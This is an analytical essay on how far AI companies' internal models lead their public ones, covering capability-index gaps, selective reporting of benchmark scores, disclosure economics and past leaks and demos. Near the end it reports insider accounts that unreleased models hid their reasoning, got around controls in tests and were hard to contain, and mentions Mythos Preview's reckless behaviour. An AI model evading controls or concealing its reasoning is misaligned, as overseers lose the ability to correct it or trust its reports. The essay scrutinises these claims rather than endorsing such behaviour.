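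A short lag is less reassuring when progress is fast. At 1.3 points a month, a six-month lag leaves customers nearly 8 points behind. If the pace doubled, a three-month lag would leave them just as far behind. Patel makes this point about the coming years, but the pace may have doubled already.

Model 2 had a much smaller lead. An article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026), gives AECI scores of 158.91 for Mythos Preview, 161.29 for Mythos 5 and 162.79 for Model 2, which it credits to a social media user called prinz. If these scores are right, Model 2 scored 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5, which is less than three weeks of progress at the newer pace or five weeks at the older one. The article reports that Model 2 was stronger in some areas, weaker in others and slightly better overall.

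### The snapshots on METR's graph

The best public evidence about the gap is a graph in METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. Anthropic gave METR access to much of its internal data for the assessment. The graph shows AECI scores for Anthropic's public models and for internal snapshots. METR dates each internal snapshot by when most Anthropic employees could use it. The snapshots include an early version of Mythos Preview from late February and Model 4 from late September.

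Jacob Brinton's essay *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, posted on 24 November, argues for a limit on what companies may use internally. In it, Brinton used the graph to compare, for each day between those two snapshots, the internal score with that of the models the public could use. The average gap was about 5 points, or 5.4 after allowing for the period when Fable was off the market. A different way of counting lowers it to 4.5.

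Five points is about two months of progress at 2.4 points a month, or nearly four months at the older pace. The two-month figure is close to Shlegeris's guess of 2.5 months for the insiders' advantage. The two may agree partly by luck, because his guess covers much more than the models' abilities. But they are based on different evidence, and neither implies that Anthropic was a year ahead of its own products in 2026.

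The gap also varies widely around the average. It grows when staff get a new model and shrinks when the public gets one. It can also grow without any model improving, as it did when Fable was unavailable.

METR's dating rule probably understates the gap for the insiders with the earliest access, since a few researchers presumably had each snapshot before most employees did. But the graph compares Anthropic's internal models only with Anthropic's public ones, so Brinton's figure overstates how far behind the public was on days when a rival was selling a better model than Anthropic's best public one.

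### How internal models change the trend

Including internal models also makes AI progress look faster. It becomes much harder to argue that ability jumped once, with Mythos, and then kept rising at the old rate, an argument that Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says could be made from public models alone. With the latest internal snapshots included, the estimated pace since October 2025 rises from about 1.7 times the earlier rate to about 1.9 times.

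The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, goes further and says that the acceleration is visible only when one accounts for internal models.

A delay in release can hide an acceleration in two ways. If the public always gets a model three months after the staff do, the public curve has the same shape as the internal one but runs three months late, so public data show the old pace for the first three months after progress speeds up. If the delay grows from one month to four over a year, the public sees only nine months of internal progress in those twelve months, and an internal pace of 2.4 points a month would look like 1.8 from outside.

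If Mythos was a single jump, progress would return to about 15.5 points a year, but if it was the start of a faster trend, progress would continue at nearly 29 points a year. After one more year, the two forecasts would be about 13 points apart, well over twice Brinton's average gap.

Wildeford's "only" is too strong. An estimate of 1.7 already implied a large acceleration, and Mowshowitz found that estimate in a system card Anthropic had published. The increase to 1.9 is also small compared with the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's 95 per cent confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8, which includes 1.7.

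The scores quoted for the summer fit a single jump better than a lasting acceleration. Model 2 scored 3.9 points above Mythos Preview. If staff got Model 2 close to the 15 July cut-off, Anthropic had gained 0.8 points a month since its employees first used Mythos Preview, or 1.2 a month since it announced that model. Neither rate is faster than the older trend. Model 2 may have arrived before July, which would make both rates higher, and a period that starts just after a big jump will always look slow. Still, the case for a lasting acceleration seems to depend heavily on the later snapshots.

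### How far to trust the index

METR's estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on which reasonable choices one makes in the analysis. If the earlier rate was 15.5 points a year, Brinton's 5-point gap is worth three and a half months of progress at the slow end of that range and about 40 days at the fast end. People who agree on the gap in points could therefore disagree by a factor of more than two about the gap in time.

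When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny describes METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is a correction. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do, so that its models look weaker on the index by comparison.

Estimates of Mythos Preview's capabilities also conflicted in the spring. On Anthropic's index, the model broke away from the previous trend. Todd reports that outsiders estimated its score on Epoch's public index to be about where the existing trend predicted. Those estimates were rough too, because Epoch had not published an official score. But if the break appears mainly on tests that Anthropic chose and nobody else can run, the true gap in April may have been smaller than 8 points.

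The scale may also have changed. Mythos Preview appears at about 161 on the April graph, but the score quoted in August was 158.91. Some of the difference could come from reading the graph by eye, and some from changes in the mix of benchmarks. Subtracting a score in one document from a score in another would be a mistake, because a two-point error is larger than Model 2's lead over Mythos 5.

Better models are also harder to score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities of public models are becoming harder to measure, even though outsiders can test those models freely. Anthropic has the same problem with its internal models. 新智元 quotes the company as saying that its most specific task-based tests no longer register improvements. An index built from tests that models have nearly mastered will tend to understate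 the gap between the most capable models.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and that it's uncertain how well the findings apply to messier work. One of Anthropic's internal tests, CoBench, comes closer to such work because it uses the company's real research and engineering tasks. According to 新智元, Model 2 succeeded on 62.8 per cent of them, 8 percentage points more than Mythos Preview, while Anthropic's human researchers managed 85 per cent. Model 2 therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between Mythos Preview and the researchers. For someone worried about AI speeding up AI research, that is probably more important than 3.9 points on the AECI.

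### The same model with more compute

Companies also run their models with much more computing power than most customers pay for. This can give them an advantage even when both have the same model. Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of solving a hard problem on each attempt. A customer who tries once will almost certainly conclude that the model can't do it. A company that makes a hundred independent attempts has an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The company still has to recognise the right answer, so the advantage is largest in fields like mathematics and programming, where a computer can do much of the checking.

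Wildeford puts the difference at "like 10,000x". The published figures suggest it varies widely between customers. Liberty reports company figures showing that by mid-August 2026 the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices. The research staff as a whole were getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day a human worked.

*AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) compares a 36-hour research run inside a company with 36 hours on a $200-a-month subscription. The company's run takes 31 million tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write. The subscription's limit over that time is about 3 million tokens, worth $125 at list prices. A subscriber who uses the full allowance therefore gets about $83 worth a day, and the median OpenAI researcher uses roughly seven times as much. Wildeford's figure would be right for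 someone who uses six cents' worth a day, as a casual user may.

Money explains much of this difference. Parekh prices the 36-hour run at about $1,250, which a university or a business could pay, but customers cannot buy the same run on Model 2. The two advantages also multiply, because the company can make its hundred attempts with the better model. Cotra reports that Anthropic's staff informally estimate the boost to their own work from internal models at about 12 times. That estimate is unreliable because people are poor judges of their own productivity. But a model's index score would not capture this boost, which depends on how much people can use the model as well as on how good it is.

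### What other companies would have to publish

METR's graph covers only one company. Sottiaux's remark shows that OpenAI valued its head start with Astra, but moving a plan forward by six months doesn't show how much better the model was or how long staff had it.

To compare companies, outsiders would need to know when most employees at each one could first use each internal snapshot, and when the public gained or lost access to each model. They would also need scores for the internal and public models on the same tests, with the same computing power per attempt. No company should have trained its models to pass these tests, and someone other than the developer should run them. Data on how much computing power each company uses to run its internal models would show how far the scores understate its advantage. A company could publish all this without explaining how it trains its models, although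 its rivals would learn how far ahead it was.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the most important missing cases. If their gaps in 2026 were also around 5 points, Shlegeris's view that outsiders are a couple of months behind would hold for the industry, not only for Anthropic. If either company's gap was 10 points or more and still widening, Acharya and Delaney's alarm would be easier to justify.

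## What can be inferred from evidence that a company has selected

Until companies publish comparable data on their internal models, outsiders have to judge those models largely from results that the companies choose to show. Outsiders learn little from even a true result if the company would probably have had something equally impressive to show with a much weaker model. They can use basic probability theory to judge how strong such evidence is. It also helps with the harder problem of what to conclude when a company shows nothing.

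### One success out of many attempts

Suppose a model succeeds at a difficult task 10 per cent of the time. The company runs it 30 times in private and publishes a success if it gets one. The chance that all 30 attempts fail is 0.9^30, or about 4 per cent, so the company has about a 96 per cent chance of getting a success to publish. If the model succeeded 90 per cent of the time, the company would be practically certain to get one.

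An outsider can use the likelihood ratio, the standard measure of the strength of evidence, to judge which of these models the company has. It is the probability of seeing the published success if the company has the better model, divided by the probability if it has the weaker one. Here the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.96, or about 1.04, so someone who thought the two models equally likely beforehand should now give the better one a 51 per cent chance. If the company had instead announced a single attempt in advance and the model had succeeded, the ratio would have been 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, and the same person should have given the better model a 90 per cent chance.

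| Private attempts | Chance that the 10% model succeeds at least once | Chance that the 90% model does | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 9 |
| 5 | 41% | Over 99.9% | 2.4 |
| 10 | 65% | Almost 100% | 1.5 |
| 30 | 96% | Almost 100% | 1.04 |

The published success is evidence that the model is not very weak. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance on each attempt would have only a 3 per cent chance of succeeding in 30 tries, so a success is about 32 times as likely from the 10 per cent model. A selected demonstration is therefore decent evidence that a model can do something, but poor evidence that it can do it reliably. Reliability hardly matters for the Riemann proof, because one correct proof is enough, but it matters a great deal for a model that edits a company's code without supervision.

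Failed attempts can also be harder to spot when they are spread across different tasks. A company might try 30 tasks once each and publish the one that worked, and the arithmetic would be the same as for 30 runs of one task. This can happen without any intent to mislead, because staff naturally share the outputs that impressed them and often nobody counts the rest.

### The best of 27 variants

Selection inflates scores as well. Any test score is partly luck, because different questions or judges would have produced a slightly different score. If a company tests 27 equally good variants of a model and publishes only the highest score, that variant scored highest because of luck. If the errors in the scores are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of the 27 will be on average about two standard deviations above the variants' true score. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the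 published score would be about 20 points too high on average.

The number 27 comes from a real case reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of Chatbot Arena. On this website, users type a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into a rating for each model. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose own models compete on the site. They combined data on about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

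*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that some providers were testing several variants in private and publishing only the score they liked best. In contests sampled between January and March 2025, the researchers identified 27 private variants from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. The researchers found no private variants from academic labs. According to the paper's later conference version, the provider with 27 variants went on to publish a model that ranked second.

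Singh and colleagues also tested the effect by submitting two identical copies of a small Cohere model without telling the organisers that they were the same. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four models from other companies or labs ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. In a simulation, the best score rose steadily with the number of variants. The paper's figures for this increase are inconsistent, at about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary and about 50 points from 20 in the main text.

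LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine. It pointed out that the size of the simulated gain depended on a variance the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated that a provider that tested 50 variants with 3,000 votes would gain only about 11 points.

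The two sides disagree mostly about how noisy each score still is when the provider makes its choice, which depends on how many votes it waits for. The smaller model's scores had a margin of error of about 21 points either way. If that is the usual 95 per cent interval, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score some 22 points too high. LMArena's figure of 11 points from 50 tests implies a standard deviation of about 5.

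LMArena also objected that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary noise. That is true, but a provider that publishes the higher of two noisy scores is taking advantage of that noise. LMArena's better argument is that new users keep voting on a model after its release, so a lucky early score counts for less and less. It promised that if a provider had tested more than 10 variants at once, it would label the score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. It added that the variants usually do differ in quality, and that helping a company find its best one is good.

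However, nobody outside the company can cast new votes on an unreleased model. If the company publishes a score that was high by luck and then doesn't release the model, the score may never come down.

Two standard deviations is also close to the worst case. Variants of one model tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so their luck on a fixed test is similar, and picking the best one inflates the score less. If their errors have a correlation of *r*, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − *r*). *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) measured this correlation for a family of closely related models. It was 0.46 when the choice of individual questions was treated as the source of luck, and 0.92 on one of the tests when the choice of whole subjects was treated as the source. At those values, the inflation from 27 variants would be about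 1.5 or 0.6 standard deviations instead of 2. Chatbot Arena's variants face different users and prompts, so their luck should be closer to independent.

Outsiders rarely know how many variants a company tried. Yang and Chen ask how many hidden attempts it would take before a published lead could be explained by luck. They audited another ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, by examining 394 pairs of adjacently ranked models. In 391 pairs, the lead was too small to be statistically convincing even if the provider had tested only one model. One of the other three leads would stop being convincing if the provider had tested three or more variants. An outsider reading a company's chart should therefore check the margins of error first, because many small leads are unconvincing even without any selection.

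### What silence means

A company can also leave out a result. Economists have argued that this shouldn't succeed in hiding bad news. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may stay silent but may not lie. If the box held three apples, the seller could say "at least three" and get a better price than by staying silent. The same is true of any number above zero, so a buyer who hears nothing should conclude that the box is empty.

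Smith illustrates this in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose only those above 3.8 reveal their grades. The silent students then average 2.9, so those above 2.9 do better by revealing theirs. Once they do, the remaining silent students average 2.45, and those above 2.45 have the same reason to reveal. Economists call this process unravelling, and it continues until only the worst student has nothing to gain by revealing.

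Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product. If the buyer can absorb only a few of them, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item shown. An outsider could read a company's list of successes in the same way if they knew how many results the company chose from.

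Milgrom acknowledged that his result depends on an extreme assumption, that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) examined why managers withhold information that competitors couldn't use, such as earnings forecasts. In his model, investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news, so managers with bad news can conceal it by staying silent. Jung and Kwon developed the idea in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988).

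The effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a model's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the company has a test result that reveals it exactly. The company wants outsiders to think as highly of the model as possible. If outsiders estimate the quality of a model at *y* when its company publishes nothing, the company will publish a result above *y* and withhold one below it.

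Silent companies are therefore of two kinds. Half of all companies have no result, and their models have an average quality of 0.5. A further *y*/2 of all companies have a result below *y*, and their models average *y*/2. Outsiders who understand this will estimate a silent company's model at the average of the two groups, weighted by size:

*y = (½ × ½ + y/2 × y/2) ÷ (½ + y/2)*

Multiplying out gives *y*² + 2*y* − 1 = 0, and the positive solution is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. So a company hides any result below 0.41. About 29 per cent of silent companies are hiding a result, and those companies' models average 0.21, half of what outsiders assume.

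*Module 4* (Jiang, 2025) gives the equation for the threshold, *y*, for any chance *p* that the company has no result. If quality is spread evenly, *y* = √*p* ÷ (1 + √*p*). When outsiders are 90 per cent sure that the company has a result, the threshold falls to 0.24. Even when they are 99 per cent sure, it is 0.09, so a small doubt lets the company hide quite a lot of bad news.

Outsiders can infer less from missing results when a model is unreleased. If a company omits a standard benchmark when it announces a public model, readers can reasonably suspect a poor score, and anyone can run the test. But outsiders may not know that an internal model exists, let alone whether anyone has measured how often it conceals its mistakes.

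Disclosure can also hurt a company, for example by helping competitors. Smith and Jiang both describe this explanation for silence, which goes back to the economist Robert Verrecchia. If that harm is 0.1 on the same scale, the company will publish only results above 0.2, even when everyone knows it has a result. A silent company may then have a mediocre result rather than a terrible one, so outsiders can't assume the worst.

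In all these models, a company wants to look as good as possible, which isn't always true of an AI company. Revealing a very strong internal AI model might prompt competitors to hurry or governments to intervene. Smith mentions work by Wagenhofer (1990) in which a firm whose good news could provoke someone to harm it sometimes discloses only moderate results. Silence about an unreleased model could therefore mean that it is disappointing or alarmingly good. This is a serious obstacle to applying Grossman's argument to dangerous capabilities.

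People also don't reason as the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran experiments in which a sender could reveal information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. The public seldom gets such feedback about internal models, because the hidden results rarely come out.

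However, real managers disclose bad news more often than these models predict. Smith suggests they may want a reputation for being open, or fear lawsuits if they stay silent. Similar motives could explain why Anthropic published accounts of Mythos Preview's reckless behaviour.

### Claims nobody can check

Grossman's seller can't lie about how many apples he is selling, because the buyer will eventually count them. When an executive says that an unreleased model is astonishing, outsiders have no similar way to check. Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can verify it.

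Such statements can still be informative if the speaker's interests are close enough to the listener's. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) found that a speaker who knows the truth will then reveal only a range that contains it. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) works through a version with specific numbers. Suppose again that a model's quality can be anywhere between 0 and 1. The public wants an accurate estimate, and the company wants the public's estimate to be 0.1 too high.

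The company can't credibly state an exact figure. If the public believed such figures, a company with a model of quality 0.5 would say 0.6, so the public would stop believing them. But the company can credibly say whether the quality is above or below 0.3. The public would then estimate 0.65 or 0.15, the middle of each range. A company whose model is at exactly 0.3 wants an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from both estimates, so it has no preference between the two messages. Companies with better models prefer the higher estimate and those with worse models prefer the lower one, so neither group gains by lying.

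The more the company wants to exaggerate, the lower the dividing line. It reaches zero when the company wants the estimate to be 0.25 too high, and from then on the public learns nothing from the company's statements. The public also learns nothing from a company that wants the highest possible estimate whatever the truth is. A company that will soon sell the model has more reason for restraint than one that never intends to release it, because customers will find out if it exaggerated.

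Comparisons are more believable than praise. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two products and would be equally happy to sell either, so it has no reason to lie about which is better. Telling the buyer which is better raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. By the same logic, a company's statement that its internal model is better at mathematics than at biology may be more believable than a statement that it is brilliant at both, unless the company has a reason to play down one of them.

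A statement is better evidence of what the speaker believes when making it means giving something up. Daniel Kokotajlo's willingness to lose his equity is good evidence that he meant his criticism of OpenAI, though he could still have been wrong.

### What makes a disclosure informative

A company helps the public most by committing itself before it knows the result. In the first example, announcing a single attempt in advance raised the likelihood ratio from 1.04 to 9. But the announcement has to come before any private rehearsal. A company that had privately tried 30 tasks could announce a public attempt at the one its model does best, and success would show that the model is reliable at that task but almost nothing about the others. It is therefore better if someone else chooses the tasks, or if they are new to everyone.

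If a company hasn't committed itself in advance, it can at least report how many attempts it made and how many failed. Three successes in 30 independent attempts would put the model's success rate between about 2 and 27 per cent, which is imprecise but easily rules out 90 per cent. Reporting a few failures is less useful than reporting the total, since a company can select its failures as well. Anthropic admitted in its August post that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but it also reported a striking success on a related problem.

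Singh and colleagues recommend that leaderboard organisers publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a provider can test at once, perhaps to three. The highest score among three equally good variants is on average 0.85 standard deviations too high, compared with 2 for the highest among 27. Publishing every score would help more than limiting the number of variants, because readers could then work out the effect of selection.

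A company that won't publish its results could still publish a list of the tests it has run. In Dye's model, a company can hide a bad result because outsiders aren't sure the result exists. A complete list would remove that doubt, and the company would then have to publish the result or explain why it was withholding it. Publishing the list might do the company little harm, since a test's name usually helps a rival less than the score does. But the list and any count of attempts would be the company's own claims, and someone would have to check them against its records.

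## What leaks, staff accounts and demonstrations have told outsiders

Like companies, employees who talk to reporters choose what to reveal, and so do the reporters. Many of these accounts, and many companies' demonstrations, are now old enough to compare with what came out later. Outsiders sometimes believed too much, and sometimes dismissed a claim because part of it was far-fetched, missing the part that was true.

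### Demonstrations that ran ahead of the product

On 6 December 2023 Google announced Gemini, its rival to GPT-4, with a six-minute video. A person draws a duck, hides a ball under a cup and plays rock, paper, scissors, while Gemini seems to watch and talk about what it sees. Viewers could reasonably conclude that Google had a model they could talk to over live video. When the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked how the video was made, Google said it had shown the model still frames from the footage and typed the prompts. According to Google's blog post, staff had given the model pictures of all three hand gestures and a hint that it was a game. In the video's caption, Google disclosed only that it had shortened the delays and the answers.

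Google had spent a year trying to catch up with OpenAI, so it badly needed Gemini to look good. Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, said that the prompts and answers were real and that the video illustrated what developers might build. His defence is partly fair, because the model did recognise the game. But working out a game from three photographs and a hint is much easier than following a live scene. Google's customers could talk to Gemini about live video from a phone camera in spring 2025, about 16 months after the video.

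OpenAI's preview of o3 misled people in a less obvious way. On 20 December 2024, before the public could use this reasoning model, the company announced that it had achieved remarkable scores on two tests. One was ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles that are easy for most people but had been very hard for earlier models. The other was FrontierMath, a collection of extremely difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI. OpenAI said no other model had solved more than 2 per cent of them. When o3 went on sale in April 2025, its scores were much lower.

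| Test | Preview, December 2024 | Released o3, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power | 41% and 53%, at the low and medium reasoning settings |
| FrontierMath | Over 25%, in OpenAI's test | About 10%, in Epoch AI's test |

OpenAI told the ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains the puzzles, that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and other products. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or better supporting software to get its FrontierMath score, and noted that the two tests used different sets of problems. OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath and had copies of most of the problems, which Epoch disclosed only around the time of the announcement.

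The ARC Prize Foundation had run the December puzzle test itself, and nobody has shown that its figures were wrong. But customers couldn't use them to judge what they would get, because OpenAI sold a different model. The preview was still quite a good guide to what was coming. In August 2025 Epoch tested GPT-5, which anyone could use, and it solved about 25 per cent of the FrontierMath problems.

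### Sound observations, doubtful conclusions

In June 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, believed the company's unreleased chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine's job was to check whether it used discriminatory or hateful language. He published a conversation in which LaMDA's replies described feelings and a fear of being turned off. He had combined several sessions and edited his own questions. He wanted Google to ask for LaMDA's consent before experimenting on it. Google said that its ethicists and technologists had reviewed his concerns and that the evidence didn't support them. It suspended him and later dismissed him for breaking confidentiality.

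Most AI researchers sided with Google, with good reason, since a program trained on human conversation will talk about feelings whether or not it has any. Nothing since then has settled the matter in Lemoine's favour. But his transcript was also evidence that Google had a program that could discuss *Les Misérables* and make up a fable on request, when few people outside the industry had used anything like it. It was a good early clue to how well the next chatbots would talk, and readers who took the story to be only about an eccentric engineer missed it. ChatGPT gave the public a similar experience five months later.

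Microsoft's researchers had better evidence for a claim almost as big. In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck, who has since moved to OpenAI, and 13 colleagues published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They had used an early version of GPT-4 for months before its release. Over about a month, while OpenAI was still training the model, they repeatedly asked it to draw a unicorn in a language meant for scientific diagrams, and the drawings got better. When they asked it how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, it gave a sensible plan. They concluded that one could reasonably view GPT-4 as an early, incomplete version of artificial general intelligence, meaning a system about as broadly capable as a person.

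Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and some academics called the paper publicity in the form of research. The researchers admitted that their approach was subjective and informal. Outsiders couldn't repeat the tests, because OpenAI had given the public version further safety training, and Microsoft said that version was less powerful. Still, people who used GPT-4 soon confirmed that it could write code, pass professional exams and explain jokes. The paper was also right that GPT-4 was poor at planning ahead, so it failed at problems where it had to try something and go back. The disagreement over the title was mostly about what counts as general intelligence, so more access to the model would not have settled it.

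The public had less evidence for judging the reports about Q*. On 22 November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, Reuters reported that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery that could threaten humanity. Some staff thought a project called Q* might be a breakthrough because, with vast computing resources, it could reportedly solve certain mathematics problems at the level of schoolchildren. Reuters had not seen the letter, and a source told The Verge that the board never received one. The sources were anonymous, and nearly everyone at OpenAI was then taking sides over Altman.

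Some outsiders built elaborate theories from the project's name. Others found school mathematics unimpressive because GPT-4 could already do a lot of it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told people to ignore the "complete nonsense" about Q*, but guessed that it was an attempt to make models plan. His guess was close. In July 2024 Reuters connected Q* to the project that became o1, which OpenAI released that September. On a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems, compared with 12 per cent for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time.

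The insiders who were excited about Q* were right that it mattered, and the outsiders who were unimpressed by the school problems were wrong. The method was important because it let a model get better answers by reasoning for longer. The leak didn't describe the method, so outsiders had little chance of judging the result correctly. The claim about a threat to humanity is still unsupported.

### Claims that held up

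On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school-age mathematicians. The model scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI said that it had worked under contest conditions, in two sessions of four and a half hours without the internet or other tools. Three former medallists marked the proofs for the company. OpenAI did not plan to release a model this good at mathematics for several months.

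Outsiders had reasons for doubt. Researchers at MathArena, a site that tests models on new competition problems, had just tried the best public models on the same questions. The top model scored 13 points, and a bronze medal required 19. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that such results depend heavily on the conditions, such as how many attempts the model gets and who picks the best one. He declined to comment on any results whose methods the company had not disclosed in advance.

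But OpenAI had published the proofs, so mathematicians could read them. Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score for its own model, whose answers the contest's official coordinators had marked. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang then had Gemini 2.5 Pro, the public model that had scored 13, check and revise its own proofs many times. They reported that it too solved five problems. In November the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that anyone could download and reported the same result for it. OpenAI's claim was true, and outsiders had also been underestimating the public models, because they had mostly tried them in a simple way.

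The first news of Claude Mythos was also largely accurate, although it got out by accident. On 26 March 2026, Nolan reported in Fortune (*Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*, 2026) on a draft announcement that Anthropic had left in a public data store. The company's publishing software made every uploaded file public unless someone changed a setting. Two security researchers had found the store, which held close to 3,000 unpublished files. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026), the draft had two versions, which were identical except that one called the model Mythos and the other called it Capybara.

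In the draft, Anthropic described the model as larger than any in its Opus series and "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". It planned to give organisations that defend software an early start. When Fortune asked, a spokesperson confirmed that the model existed and called it "a step change". Anthropic doesn't seem to have chosen the timing, but it wrote the draft to announce a product. A leak of this kind is good evidence of what a company plans to say, but no better than an advertisement as evidence that the product is good.

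Twelve days later Anthropic announced the model and gave it to selected organisations, as planned. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that those organisations found more than 10,000 serious software flaws in the first weeks, and that METR found the model could handle tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests could measure. Schneier, Marcus and the other critics went on to dispute whether the model was "far ahead" of its rivals.

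Two details in the files deserved more attention. Anthropic had written that the model was expensive to run. That is a commercial reason for a slow release, so outsiders can't assume the whole delay was for safety. The files also included a plan for a retreat at an English country house, where the heads of European companies would experience unreleased Claude capabilities because they were potential customers.

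### A warning that nobody outside can check yet

Mills's Axios report of 24 November 2026 drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, much broader sourcing than the stories about LaMDA or Q* had. They said that many employees no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be released safely, and that these models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely.

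Axios published no transcripts or measurements. Readers can't tell how many of the two dozen people had used the models, since some of the sources for the wider debate were outside the companies. Nor can they tell how many employees Axios meant by "many", or in which tests the models were hard to control. The longest quotation from a researcher is only a prediction, though it may well be right, that future models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

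The sources' interests are hard to judge. Some want to win an argument inside their companies, and a newspaper story can help them do it. But Anthropic had gone public only five days earlier, and employees who own shares don't obviously gain from news that the company may be unable to sell its best products. Critics of the industry would reply that frightening stories have helped sell AI before.

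Neither company's reply contradicted the main claim. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the hardest safety work was still ahead and that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Senior staff had already said similar things under their own names. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment wrote that development was quickly becoming too fast "for us to keep safe".

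Other outlets soon repeated the Axios story. About five hours later, Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026) retold it in more emotional language, but it cited the same two dozen sources and so added no independent evidence.

In the LaMDA and Q* cases, insiders had noticed something real about what the model could do, but their claims about what it meant were wrong or went beyond their evidence. These cases suggest giving a fair amount of belief to the sources' reports of models that hide their reasoning or get around controls in tests, especially as Anthropic had described milder versions of the same behaviour in Mythos Preview. But the conclusion that no one can ever release such models safely depends on research that nobody has done yet. No public evidence yet shows whether the sources overstated or understated the problem.

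### How fast staff feel and how fast the models improve

Employees also estimate how much AI speeds up their work, a claim that sounds easier to check. In October 2026, Anthropic's staff put the speedup at about 12 times, voting with emoji in informal Slack polls. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes this figure as an average for the best internal model. METR estimated that the company's models were improving at about twice the old pace. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. The staff estimated the speedup in their own work, while METR estimated the pace of model improvement, so the two numbers could both be right.

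They measure different things. The 12 is about a person's tasks, and the 2 is about the company's results. An employee who writes code 12 times faster still has to attend meetings, decide which experiments are worth running and wait for a colleague to review the code. Engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law: speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts hold it up. If AI makes a researcher 12 times faster at 80 per cent of the job and no faster at the rest, the speed-up for the whole job is

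*1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 12) = 3.75*

Faster researchers also have to share the same chips. If this makes progress grow only with the square root of their effort, so that four times the effort doubles the pace, then researchers who work 3.75 times as fast speed up progress by a factor of about 1.9. The 80 per cent and the square root are illustrative, and other plausible choices would give 1.5 or 3. But a company's staff can be 12 times faster at much of their work while its models improve twice as fast.

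The two numbers also use different baselines. Staff compared their work with the model against their work without it. METR compared Anthropic's progress in October 2026 with its progress between March 2024 and October 2025, when employees already had some help from AI.

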